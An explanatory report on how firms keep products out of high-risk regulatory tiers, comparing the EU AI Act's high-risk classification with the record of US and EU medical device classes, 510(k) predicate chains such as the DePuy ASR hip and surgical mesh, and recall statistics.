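# How developers may keep AI systems out of high-risk regulatory tiers, judged by the record of medical devices

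## What is a risk tier, and who decides which tier a product falls into?

A risk tier is a legal category that determines how many duties apply to a product, based on the risk that lawmakers or regulators assign to it. The United States has sorted medical devices into three tiers since 1976, so a tongue depressor and an implanted defibrillator must meet very different requirements before they can be sold. The European Union sorts devices into four. In 2024 it applied the method to artificial intelligence with the AI Act, which bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most others alone.

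The firm that makes a product usually makes the first judgement about which tier it belongs in. A lighter tier saves the firm money and months of waiting, which gives it a reason to interpret the rules, word its sales material or design the product so that it qualifies for one. Tier avoidance means doing this within the letter of the law, so that a product ends up in a lighter tier than its risk warrants. Misclassification is a broader term for any placement in the wrong tier, including by accident.

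### Why the lines exist, and why firms crowd them

A risk tier is a rough forecast of risk, made in advance for a whole kind of product. It is a compromise between putting the same duties on every product and setting duties for each product individually. Uniform duties would either require too much paperwork from bandage makers or let pacemakers be sold on the evidence expected for a bandage. Setting duties individually would require officials to examine each product from scratch, and no regulator has the staff for that.

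Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the AI Act as the result of two comparisons. Legislators first weigh the harm a system may do to health, safety or fundamental rights against the purpose it serves. They then weigh the risk that regulation would remove against the burden it would place on providers (the firms that put a system on the market under their own name), deployers (those who use it) and the authorities. If the burden would outweigh the reduction in risk, legislators accept the risk and do not regulate the system.

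Risk rises gradually, while duties jump at each tier boundary. Two products on either side of a line may be almost equally dangerous, yet one needs a clinical trial and the other only a form. Moving the line only changes which products sit next to it, and adding tiers makes each jump smaller but creates more lines to argue about. Gasiola and colleagues observe that because duties grow with assessed risk, providers and deployers have an incentive to seek a lower classification, while a regulator may want a higher one to allow closer scrutiny. They also describe a problem specific to AI. The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable and how severe a harm is, but the Commission has never published a method for calculating it. A firm that calculates its own risk can engage in what they call "risk hacking", by choosing the method with the most convenient result or adjusting the features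 that the method measures.

### Device classes in the United States

Congress created the American classes in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers them. Class I devices, such as bandages, are subject only to "general controls", which require the maker to register with the FDA, list its products, label them properly, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and much diagnostic software, are also subject to "special controls" written for the device type, such as a performance test or a labelling requirement. Class III is for devices that support life or could cause serious injury, when general and special controls cannot assure their safety.

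A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from any review before sale. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which the FDA grants when a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the firm must prove that its own device is safe and effective.

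In the United States, a new device with no predicate, meaning no similar device already on the market, falls into Class III by default, however harmless it is. The firm can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the new device type in Class I or II on the ground that general controls, or general and special controls together, are enough. The AI Act has the opposite default. Its lowest tier, as Gasiola and colleagues note, is a residual category for every system that no other provision covers. An American device firm looking for a light tier therefore has to find an existing device that its product resembles, while an AI provider has to keep its product outside the descriptions of the higher tiers.

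The FDA has assigned most device types to a class by regulation, so a firm first decides which type its product belongs to. For an exempt device, no official checks that decision before sale. The FDA can dispute it later, through an inspection or a warning letter, and treat the device as unlawfully sold. With a 510(k), the agency reviews the claim before sale and can reject it by finding the device "not substantially equivalent", which leaves the device in Class III unless a De Novo request succeeds. An unsure firm can pay for a 513(g) request to get the agency's view in writing. The FDA can also move an entire device type to a higher or lower class.

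### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. It classifies devices by rules about how they work, how long they stay in the body and what they are for, rather than by a catalogue of device types. If several rules apply, the strictest one decides. Under a separate rule for software, a program whose output informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and is IIb or III if a wrong output could lead to serious deterioration or death. Software that no part of this rule covers is Class I.

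The important boundary lies between Class I and Class IIa. For a Class I device, the manufacturer itself declares that the device meets the law. For Class IIa and above, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the product or the firm's quality system before sale. A few Class I devices also need a notified body, but only to check one aspect: sterility for devices sold sterile, measurement for devices that measure something, and reuse for reusable surgical instruments.

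The manufacturer proposes the class. A notified body that disagrees can refuse the certificate, and if the two cannot agree, the national device authority decides. The Commission can also rule on a device's class at a member state's request. But no notified body reviews a device that its manufacturer puts in Class I, so only national inspectors can overturn that choice, and they act after the device is on the market.

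### The AI Act's tiers and the two ways into "high-risk"

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable risk, with nine banned practices such as social scoring; high risk; limited risk, for systems such as chatbots that must disclose what they are; and minimal or no risk. This four-level scheme is slightly misleading. RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), an article for regulatory staff at device companies, notes that the term "limited risk" appears nowhere in the Act. Disclosure duties can apply to high-risk and harmless systems alike, so they do not define a level between the two. Gasiola and colleagues likewise count only three levels. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules.

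The duties attached to a lawful system therefore depend mostly on whether it is classed as high-risk. If it is, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and run a quality management system. Otherwise, the provider may have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but often even that isn't required.

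Article 6 of the Act has two routes to the upper side.

- **Regulated products, under Article 6(1) and Annex I.** An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment under its own law. Medical devices are on the list, as are toys and lifts.
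- **Listed uses, under Article 6(2) and Annex III.** An AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in a list of sensitive uses, among them scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding on credit and identifying people remotely by their faces.

The third-party condition makes an AI tool's status under the AI Act depend on its device class. A tool that informs diagnosis is normally Class IIa or higher and needs a notified body, so it is also a high-risk AI system. A Class I device that the manufacturer certifies itself does not meet the condition and normally falls outside Article 6(1). A manufacturer that gets its software classified as Class I instead of Class IIa can therefore avoid both the notified body's review and the AI Act's high-risk duties, which is a stronger incentive than either law creates alone. Annex III limits this effect a little because it makes systems that triage emergency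 patients high-risk whatever their device class.

The provider makes the first classification on both routes. On the Annex III route, it may also use the Article 6(3) filter to judge that a listed system is not high-risk. Most listed uses get no outside check before sale, because only biometric systems may need a notified body. The power to overturn a classification lies mainly with national market surveillance authorities. The Commission's AI Office takes their place for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the provider's own corporate group, and for systems embedded in very large online platforms. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, which changes the classification for everyone who offers systems for those uses.

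None of these high-risk duties binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard, on quality management, only that October. Because the duties do not yet apply, there is no record of how AI providers behave at this boundary, but there are fifty years of records for medical devices.

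### What a lighter tier is worth

In the United States, the FDA publishes the fee for each regulatory route a medical device can take. The table shows the standard and small-business fees for the year starting 1 October 2026, listed on the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, and the number of submissions in fiscal year 2025, reported in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

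| Route | What the firm must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Submissions, FY 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | $28,653 | $7,163 | 4,151 |
| De Novo | That general or special controls suffice for a device with no predicate | $191,020 | $47,755 | 69 |
| PMA | The device's own safety and effectiveness | $636,732 | $159,183 | 90, including some related applications |

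The fee for a PMA application is about 22 times the fee for a 510(k). After approval, the firm also pays $22,286 a year for periodic reports, $95,510 to seek approval for a significant change in design, software or materials, and $44,571 for a minor one. An exempt device has no application fee, only the $13,785 that most establishments pay each year to register. For $8,596, much less than a wrong guess would cost, a firm can file a 513(g) request to ask which tier its device falls into.

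Time may matter more than fees. For submissions that arrived in fiscal year 2023, the FDA reports an average of 127 days to a 510(k) decision and 302 days to a PMA decision, including the time firms took to answer questions. The 510(k) average rose to 139 days the following year. An analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported in the trade publication MedTech Dive (2026), put the averages for the first half of 2026 at roughly 156 days for a 510(k) and 599 for a PMA.

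The two PMA figures are not quite comparable. BTIG averaged the times for approvals granted in those six months. There were only 23, and a few very old applications raised the mean, which had been about 402 days a year earlier. The FDA instead tracks the applications it receives in a given year, including some large supplements to existing approvals, and publishes the average once 95% of them have a decision. A developer planning now might expect a 510(k) to take four or five months and a PMA ten to twenty months. BTIG's analyst said the wait matters more than the rising number of authorisations, especially for smaller companies, because they use up capital while they wait.

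These sums exclude the cost of producing evidence. A PMA usually relies on clinical trials, whereas many 510(k) submissions need only bench tests and a comparison with the predicate, so the difference in total cost is larger than the difference in fees.

The AI Act's compliance costs have only been forecast, and the forecasts vary widely. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 bringing an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into line with the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 per system, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. For the Commission's €170,000 system, 17% is about €29,000, and a system would have to cost about €2.4 million to develop for 17% to reach €400,000.

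Much of the spread probably comes from what each estimate counts. A firm that already has a quality management system and good technical records pays only for the extra work on one more product, while a firm with neither must build both, and if it sells only one product, the full cost falls on that product. Most device manufacturers are in the first group, because device law already requires a quality system and the AI Act lets them add the new duties to it. A start-up selling recruitment software is more likely to be in the second, and has a stronger motive to stay out of the high-risk tier. The 2026 amendments also allow smaller companies to use simplified documentation, which should lower the upper estimates somewhat.

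Firms must weigh these savings against the fines. Yew and colleagues cite a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, but that ceiling applies to banned practices. The maximum for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. Either sum is far larger than the cost of compliance, so, as Yew and colleagues infer, firms have equally good reason to escape as many of the requirements as they can and to stay within the letter of the law while doing so.

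### Four things that look alike from outside

Yew and colleagues use the established legal term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a manoeuvre as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, goes against its intent, and benefits the firm economically. Tier avoidance is avoision that concerns classification. These criteria are harder to apply to an actual product than to state, as an invented case may show.

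Suppose four American firms have each designed a wristband that warns its wearer of an irregular heartbeat, a function the FDA treats as Class II. A year later, none has sought clearance, and all four are selling "wellness" bands, which are low-risk products that the FDA largely leaves alone.

One firm kept the warning and made an honest error in believing that it counted as wellness because it named no disease. Another removed the heartbeat analysis and now sells a pulse and step counter. Its product poses less risk and belongs in the lighter tier, which is how the tier system is meant to work, though some wearers have lost a warning they could have used. A third kept the analysis but replaced the warning with a coloured "rhythm balance" chart, printed "not for medical use" on the box and left buyers to make the obvious inference that the chart served the same purpose. If that wording would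 survive a legal challenge, this is tier avoidance. The last firm tells the FDA that its band counts steps but tells cardiologists that it detects arrhythmia, which is unlawful evasion.

A public register would show no clearance for any of the bands. Testing them would identify the one with no heartbeat analysis. Comparing what each firm tells customers with what it tells the regulator would probably expose the firm that lies. But it may be impossible to tell the sincere firm from the calculating one without internal documents, because they differ in what their staff knew and wanted when they chose the label.

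Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a provider that wrongly treated an Annex III system as not high-risk must bring it into compliance. The provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements, but the provider's own written assessment will rarely contain evidence of that purpose.

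## How does a new device inherit permission from older ones?

None of the four wristband firms asked the FDA for clearance. Most American firms with a Class II device do, and the older device they cite as a predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older one. Because clearance depends on the predicate, a firm has good reason to choose it carefully and to describe its own product in similar terms.

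Congress designed the 510(k) route for comparing new devices with older ones, and a firm can use it without trying to avoid a high-risk tier. The route becomes a way to avoid that tier when the comparison makes a product's new risks look familiar.

### The substantial equivalence test

FDA reviewers apply a test that Congress wrote into the device statute. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, a law review article critical of the agency, sets out its wording. In practice the reviewers go through these steps:

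1. They check that the predicate is legally on the market.
2. They compare intended uses. If the new device has a different one, it fails.
3. They compare the technology. A significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as a difference. If they find none, the device passes.
4. If the technology differs, they ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device fails.
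5. If the questions are the same, the firm must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Reviewers can ask for clinical data, but only if they need it for the comparison, and they must consider the least burdensome way for the firm to make its case.

A firm that wants to sell the first electronic thermometer could cite a mercury one as its predicate. Both take a patient's temperature, so the intended use is the same. The technology is different, but the main question about either instrument is whether it reads correctly, which the firm can test by putting both in the same warm water. If the electronic thermometer also indicated whether the patient had sepsis, its intended use would be different, and the mercury thermometer could not serve as its predicate.

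Real cases are rarely so clear. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, blame loose definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use" (the specific conditions and patients a device is for). Applicants have interpreted these terms broadly and reviewers have applied them inconsistently, so heavily altered devices have been accepted as equivalent to older ones. Kim also finds it unclear how the FDA decides whether a new technology raises different questions.

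A finding of equivalence determines a device's regulatory tier as well as permission to sell it. In its clearance letter for a hip implant, filed with DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005), the FDA states that the finding "results in a classification for your device".

### Why clearance does not measure safety

In 1976 thousands of medical devices were already in use. If Congress had let them stay on sale while requiring trials for every new device, their makers would have had the market to themselves. Congress therefore allowed the sale of new versions that matched the old ones. But the FDA had never assessed the old devices for safety or effectiveness, and a chain of comparisons can lead back to one of them.

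Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and she sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal device law overrode her claims. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court disagreed, describing the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 on a PMA. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Court held that a PMA does protect a manufacturer from many such claims. Firms that use the 510(k) process therefore give up a legal defence, although they need it only after a patient has been hurt.

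Lohr's device was reviewed in 1982, eight years before Congress put the present test into the statute, so it would be wrong to conclude from its review that the FDA now ignores safety. Kim goes too far in describing the route as free of any testing requirement. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) reports that surgical mesh firms had to confirm technical specifications with bench or animal tests and show that the material was compatible with living tissue. But such tests show only that a device is no worse than its predicate on the points compared. If the predicate harms patients, the new device may harm them just as often.

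Clearance also doesn't establish that two cleared products agree. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that assess plaque in the coronary arteries, makes this point about rival tools that doctors might treat as interchangeable.

### How small differences add up

Even if device B is nearly the same as device A, and C is nearly the same as B, C may be quite unlike A. This drift, called predicate creep, happens when firms repeatedly win clearance for devices slightly different from their predicates.

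Suppose that each new device keeps 95% of its predicate's design. After two steps, about 90% of the original is left. After twenty, about 36% is left, though no reviewer has seen a change of more than 5%. These numbers are invented, and there is no real unit for a share of a design. A 5% change to the surface of a joint may matter more than a complete change of packaging. Real chains can also be shorter. After seven steps at 95%, about 70% would be left, and for the total to fall to 36%, each device would have to keep only about 86% of the one before it.

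Safety can drift in the same way. Suppose each device fails 10% more often than its predicate, a difference that a small test would probably miss. After seven links, the failure rate has almost doubled.

Chains also branch, because a firm can cite several predicates and take a feature from each. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, and found a network of 50 devices. The network includes freezing probes, a gauze dissector and an endoscope positioner that the FDA files under operating tables. Lefkovich and Rothenberg argue that larger technological jumps happen when a firm combines features of well-understood devices into a new kind of device. The new device has no record of its own, even if each part has a good one.

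To detect creep without reading thousands of pages of technical files, researchers looked at product codes, the labels the FDA gives to device types. The da Vinci network contains 15 of them. Since a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, a change of code between the two deserves a closer look. The method takes little work and uses public records, but it only helps choose which files to read, because a code may change when the FDA creates a new label, and a design may change a great deal under the same code.

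Firms used to "split" a predicate by taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another that had a different use. The FDA ruled this out in its 2014 guidance on the equivalence test, but firms may still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use.

### From three abandoned hips to the ASR XL

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The FDA put these implants in Class III, the high-risk class, yet firms could get them cleared through the 510(k) route on much the same evidence as a Class II device. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) explains that the 1976 law temporarily allowed Class III device types already on the market to use this lighter route, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required PMAs. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule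 for these decisions, but in December 2012 the agency had still not made them for 19 device types.

One of those hips was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The file for its July 2008 clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, lists seven predicates and contains no clinical data. DePuy described the change as simply adding cup sizes. The new cups were 64 to 70 millimetres across and took balls of 57 to 63 millimetres. The largest earlier balls were 55 millimetres.

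The more important comparison had come three years earlier, when DePuy sought clearance for the original ASR hip. DePuy said the hip was similar in design, materials and intended use to an earlier DePuy range of metal cup liners, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and a set of DePuy heads and sleeves. Those products had predicates too. Ardaugh and colleagues traced their ancestry back through 95 devices and more than five decades to three hips sold before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash.

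Surgeons had long since stopped using all three. Patients who received them needed replacement surgery much more often than patients with other hips, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues also found that no single predicate had combined the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large heads.

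In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons had to replace the hip unusually often. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year replacement rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010.

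A five-year rate published in 2010 must come from hips that surgeons implanted by 2005, so the trouble was not confined to the sizes added in 2008. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught it, since the ASR was already doing worse than conventional hips in the Australian registry after nine months. It seems likely that a trial would have caught it, but less certain that requiring a PMA would have. Redberg pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that firms do not always have to run randomised trials even for a PMA.

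The ASR's line of earlier devices shows that nobody along the way had to establish that a metal-on-metal hip was safe. It does not prove that the ASR's fault came from the McKee-Farrar or the other two, because engineers had changed a great deal in between.

### Why a withdrawn device can still be a predicate

By law, a device stops being a valid predicate if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, but not if the manufacturer withdraws it voluntarily. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said the law obliged his staff to accept voluntarily withdrawn devices as predicates. The rule extends even to devices under a Class I recall, according to a study described in Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*.

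Some recalled devices should arguably remain available as predicates, because a recall may concern a faulty batch, a label or a sterile wrapper rather than the design. But the law also allows the use of devices that were voluntarily withdrawn because their design was dangerous. If a firm pulls a failing product before the FDA orders it to, the firm and its competitors can still use that product as a predicate. Withdrawing a predicate also does not cancel the clearances that relied on it.

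### From hernia mesh to the pelvic floor

Surgical mesh is a sheet of synthetic or biological material that supports weakened tissue. Heneghan and colleagues started with two mesh products, Mersilene and ProteGen. Surgeons had used Mersilene on hernias since 1954, and the FDA cleared ProteGen, a sling for urinary incontinence, in 1996. The researchers searched the FDA's files for products that relied on either one, directly or through intermediate devices, and found 61.

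ProteGen's own predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, as *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes. Later firms cited ProteGen as a predicate for mesh that surgeons inserted through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs sink out of place. The material moved from the abdominal wall to the urethra and then to the vaginal wall. A description such as "reinforcing soft tissue" would cover all three uses but give little indication of how the mesh would behave in each place.

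Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. Researchers later published randomised trials of some vaginal meshes, a median of five years after clearance and in one case fourteen. ProteGen had left the market by then as complications mounted, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*, but devices whose clearances traced back to it remained on the market.

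Surgical meshes more broadly show the same pattern. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as the records allow. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, and Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. Twelve of the 77 meshes descended from products that their makers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. Those products had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, so other firms had time to cite them in good faith.

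In 2012 the FDA issued 119 orders telling makers of vaginal mesh to study its safety after sale. Firms responded to 79 of them by stopping sales of the product, and to another 26 by changing its stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 the orders had produced seven studies, none with reported outcomes. Lawsuits and falling demand may explain some of the withdrawals. Still, few firms chose to gather the evidence that the equivalence route had let them skip. In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for prolapse repair into Class III.

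However, ancestry alone is a poor guide to whether a device is dangerous. The 1998 tension-free vaginal tape, a sling for incontinence, is descended from ProteGen, yet Heneghan and colleagues accept the evidence that slings of that kind are safe and effective. Patients received both good and bad descendants before there were trials that could tell them apart.

### The predicates of AI devices

Of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices that Kim counted on the FDA's list, 1,195 were cleared through the 510(k) route. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of the devices they examined, which were cleared between 2019 and 2021, had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed frequently along the chain of predicates. A tool that measures an organ and one that looks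 for disease in it may work on the same scans, but their mistakes have different consequences.

The share of predicates without AI seems to have changed little since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied the 168 machine learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. It identified the main predicate for 155 of the devices cleared through the 510(k) route. These devices had 141 different main predicates, of which 91 used AI and 50 did not. Allowing for the few predicates shared by two devices, about 53 of the 155 devices (34%) relied mainly on a predicate without AI.

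That figure covers only one generation. Even if a device's predicate uses AI, that predicate's own predicate may be an ordinary program. Kim gives the example of WRDensity, software for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its line of predicates includes products without AI and can be traced back only to 1991, because the FDA has no earlier predicate records for it.

AI chains may also lengthen faster than mesh chains did. The median predicate in the 2024 group had been on the market for 2.2 years, whereas the meshes studied by Zargar and Carr cited predicates about 4.5 years old on average. But most of the AI devices cited a single predicate, so complicated combinations like the da Vinci's are not the norm.

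Kim argues that reviewers learn almost nothing about a trained model from knowing that it has the "same technological characteristics" as an older device, because two networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different things. This is a strong argument against clearing a device on its design alone, but a weaker one when the firm tests the new model's output. For example, reviewers can compare a breast-density tool's ratings with those of radiologists in the same way whether a programmer wrote the tool's rules or a network learned them.

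The result of comparing a new device with its predicate depends on the test images. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology performed worse on data from outside their development sets. For about half the systems the loss was 5% or less, but for a few it exceeded 20%. A comparison on a convenient set of images could miss such a loss.

Kim also suggests that developers may shape their AI products to fit existing Class II categories and so avoid PMA. Only 16 of the 1,247 devices were in Class III, which is consistent with that idea. But the number would also be low if most developers were simply making image-analysis software, for which Class II categories already existed.

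### What could act as a predicate in AI law?

The AI Act has no rule that lets a provider put a system in a lighter tier by showing that it resembles another system already there, though providers could still reason that way.

Official examples are one likely starting point for a chain of inherited permission. Article 6(5) of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Suppose the guidelines listed a program that only converts CVs to a standard layout as not high-risk. A provider whose program also highlights "relevant experience" might claim that the example covers it, and a competitor whose program adds a score might then cite the highlighting program as a precedent. This is conjecture, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply and providers have had no reason to build such a chain. National authorities could prevent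 one by comparing each product with Article 6 and the original example, and by ignoring classifications that other providers have used without challenge.

A provider might also argue that its new version does the same job as an earlier one, so the old assessment still holds. The Act addresses this by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, which is similar to the treatment of pre-1976 devices. Unlike with old hip implants, though, a competitor's product cannot inherit the exemption. Providers might use a series of small updates to avoid reassessment or keep an exemption, but this is conjecture.

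Outside the high-risk tier, the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does allow a formal comparison between general-purpose AI models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip some checks, including evaluation by outside experts. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code appeared, much as a pre-1976 device could be a predicate. A later model can serve as a reference only after a full risk assessment, which seems to rule out a long chain of models that each took the shortcut. The developer must also have no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If a similar condition had applied to hip implants in 2005, DePuy could hardly have relied on a line of predicates that began with three designs surgeons had abandoned.

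## Are devices cleared by equivalence recalled more often?

The DePuy hip and the vaginal meshes became well known because they failed, so they don't show how often devices cleared through the 510(k) route fail. Recall records, which cover the whole American market, show that 510(k) devices account for nearly all recalls, but that firms recall a larger share of devices with premarket approval. Within the 510(k) route, devices that cite recalled predicates are recalled more often than others.

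### What counts as a recall

In a recall, a firm removes or corrects a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces, usually because the product is defective or could hurt someone. Many recalls are only corrections, as when a firm repairs the software in insulin pumps that stay with their owners.

The FDA grades recalls by danger, but numbers them in the opposite order to device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious. The examples and counts below come from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

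| Recall class | Likely harm | Example | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart pump catheters that pierced the left ventricle | 350 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint implants in faulty bags that let the parts oxidise | 3,468 |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits with the date of manufacture printed as the expiry date | 116 |

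A recall's class reflects the danger of a particular fault, not the product's usual danger. *Written Statement* (Hall, 2011), prepared for a US Senate committee, gives the example of a tongue depressor, which is in the lowest-risk device class. A batch contaminated with deadly bacteria would still lead to a Class I recall, the most serious kind.

Recalls are an uneven measure of harm because firms usually decide whether to issue them. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls GAO examined. The FDA ordered none of them, and has not ordered a device recall since 1992. A firm that looks hard for faults may therefore recall more products than a rival that ignores complaints. GAO describes a maker of warming blankets for hypothermia patients that had not reported cases in which its blankets burned people's skin. An FDA investigator discovered the unreported cases during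 an inspection in 2023, and the firm began a recall in December 2024.

A recall's class also doesn't always match the harm the device did. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that DePuy's hip recall was only Class II, though the hip did more harm to public health than a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year, whose recall was Class I. According to Zuckerman (2011), in *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*, prepared for the same Senate hearing, the FDA put none of the 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants from 2005 to 2009 in Class I. Replacing a failed hip cost $35,000 on average and left the patient on crutches or a walker for at least six weeks. A product can also leave the market without a recall, as Bayer's sterilisation implant Essure did.

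However, firms sometimes recall a device even when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%, according to Maisel (2011), *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*.

### Why most recalls involve 510(k) devices

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined how the devices in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. The FDA considered these devices capable of causing serious health problems or death. It had cleared 80 (71%) through the 510(k) route and approved 21 (19%) through PMA. Eight were exempt from review, and four were counterfeits or other products that had bypassed it. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the review process needed reform.

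Most devices take the 510(k) route, so most recalls will involve 510(k) devices regardless of how good the review is. Hall put the number of 510(k) submissions at around 3,500 a year, compared with 20 to 40 applications for premarket approval (PMA).

Comparing the recall rates of two routes to market requires dividing the number of recalled devices from each route by the total number that took it. Suppose 990 devices reach the market by a light route and 10 by a strict one, and firms later recall 99 of the first group (10%) and three of the second (30%). The light route accounts for 97% of the recalled devices, even though a device from the strict route was three times as likely to be recalled.

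The real figures look much like the invented ones. Dubin and colleagues took every device the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed it to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
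| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Allowing for time on the market, PMA devices had first recalls at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and first Class I recalls at 7.3 times the rate. The second ratio is based on only 16 PMA devices and could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1.

Devices need premarket approval (PMA) because their failure could kill someone, and their makers more often have to keep studying them after approval, which reveals more faults. Their recalls therefore don't show that premarket approval makes devices worse. Life-sustaining devices were also overrepresented among recalls within the 510(k) route, where Maisel found that they made up 8.5% of the recalled group but only 3.2% of the rest.

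Which route looks worse also depends partly on what counts as one device. A firm can change a PMA device many times through supplements to the original approval, and the FDA files any resulting recall under that approval. A 510(k) device that changes significantly needs a new clearance and counts as a new device. In studies cited by Dubin and colleagues, the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50, so one PMA in the table may cover many versions. An earlier study, which found Class I recalls to be twice as likely for 510(k) devices, reported nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years. Dubin and colleagues suspect that it counted supplements as separate devices.

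A fair test would send the same devices through both routes, and no researcher has done this. In testimony, Zuckerman instead asked why the FDA had treated a device as moderate-risk if it can kill when it fails in a predictable way. In 2010 Abbott recalled 359 million glucose test strips that had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The strips gave inaccurate readings, and the FDA warned that such errors can be fatal for people with diabetes.

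Hall answered that recall classes and device classes serve different purposes, as with the tongue depressor. That is right about contamination, which could happen to any product. It is less convincing for a glucose strip that misreads glucose, because measuring glucose is the strip's only purpose and a regulator could have foreseen the consequences of a wrong reading. Such recalls are useful evidence that a product may have been in too low a tier, even if recall totals cannot be used to rank the two routes.

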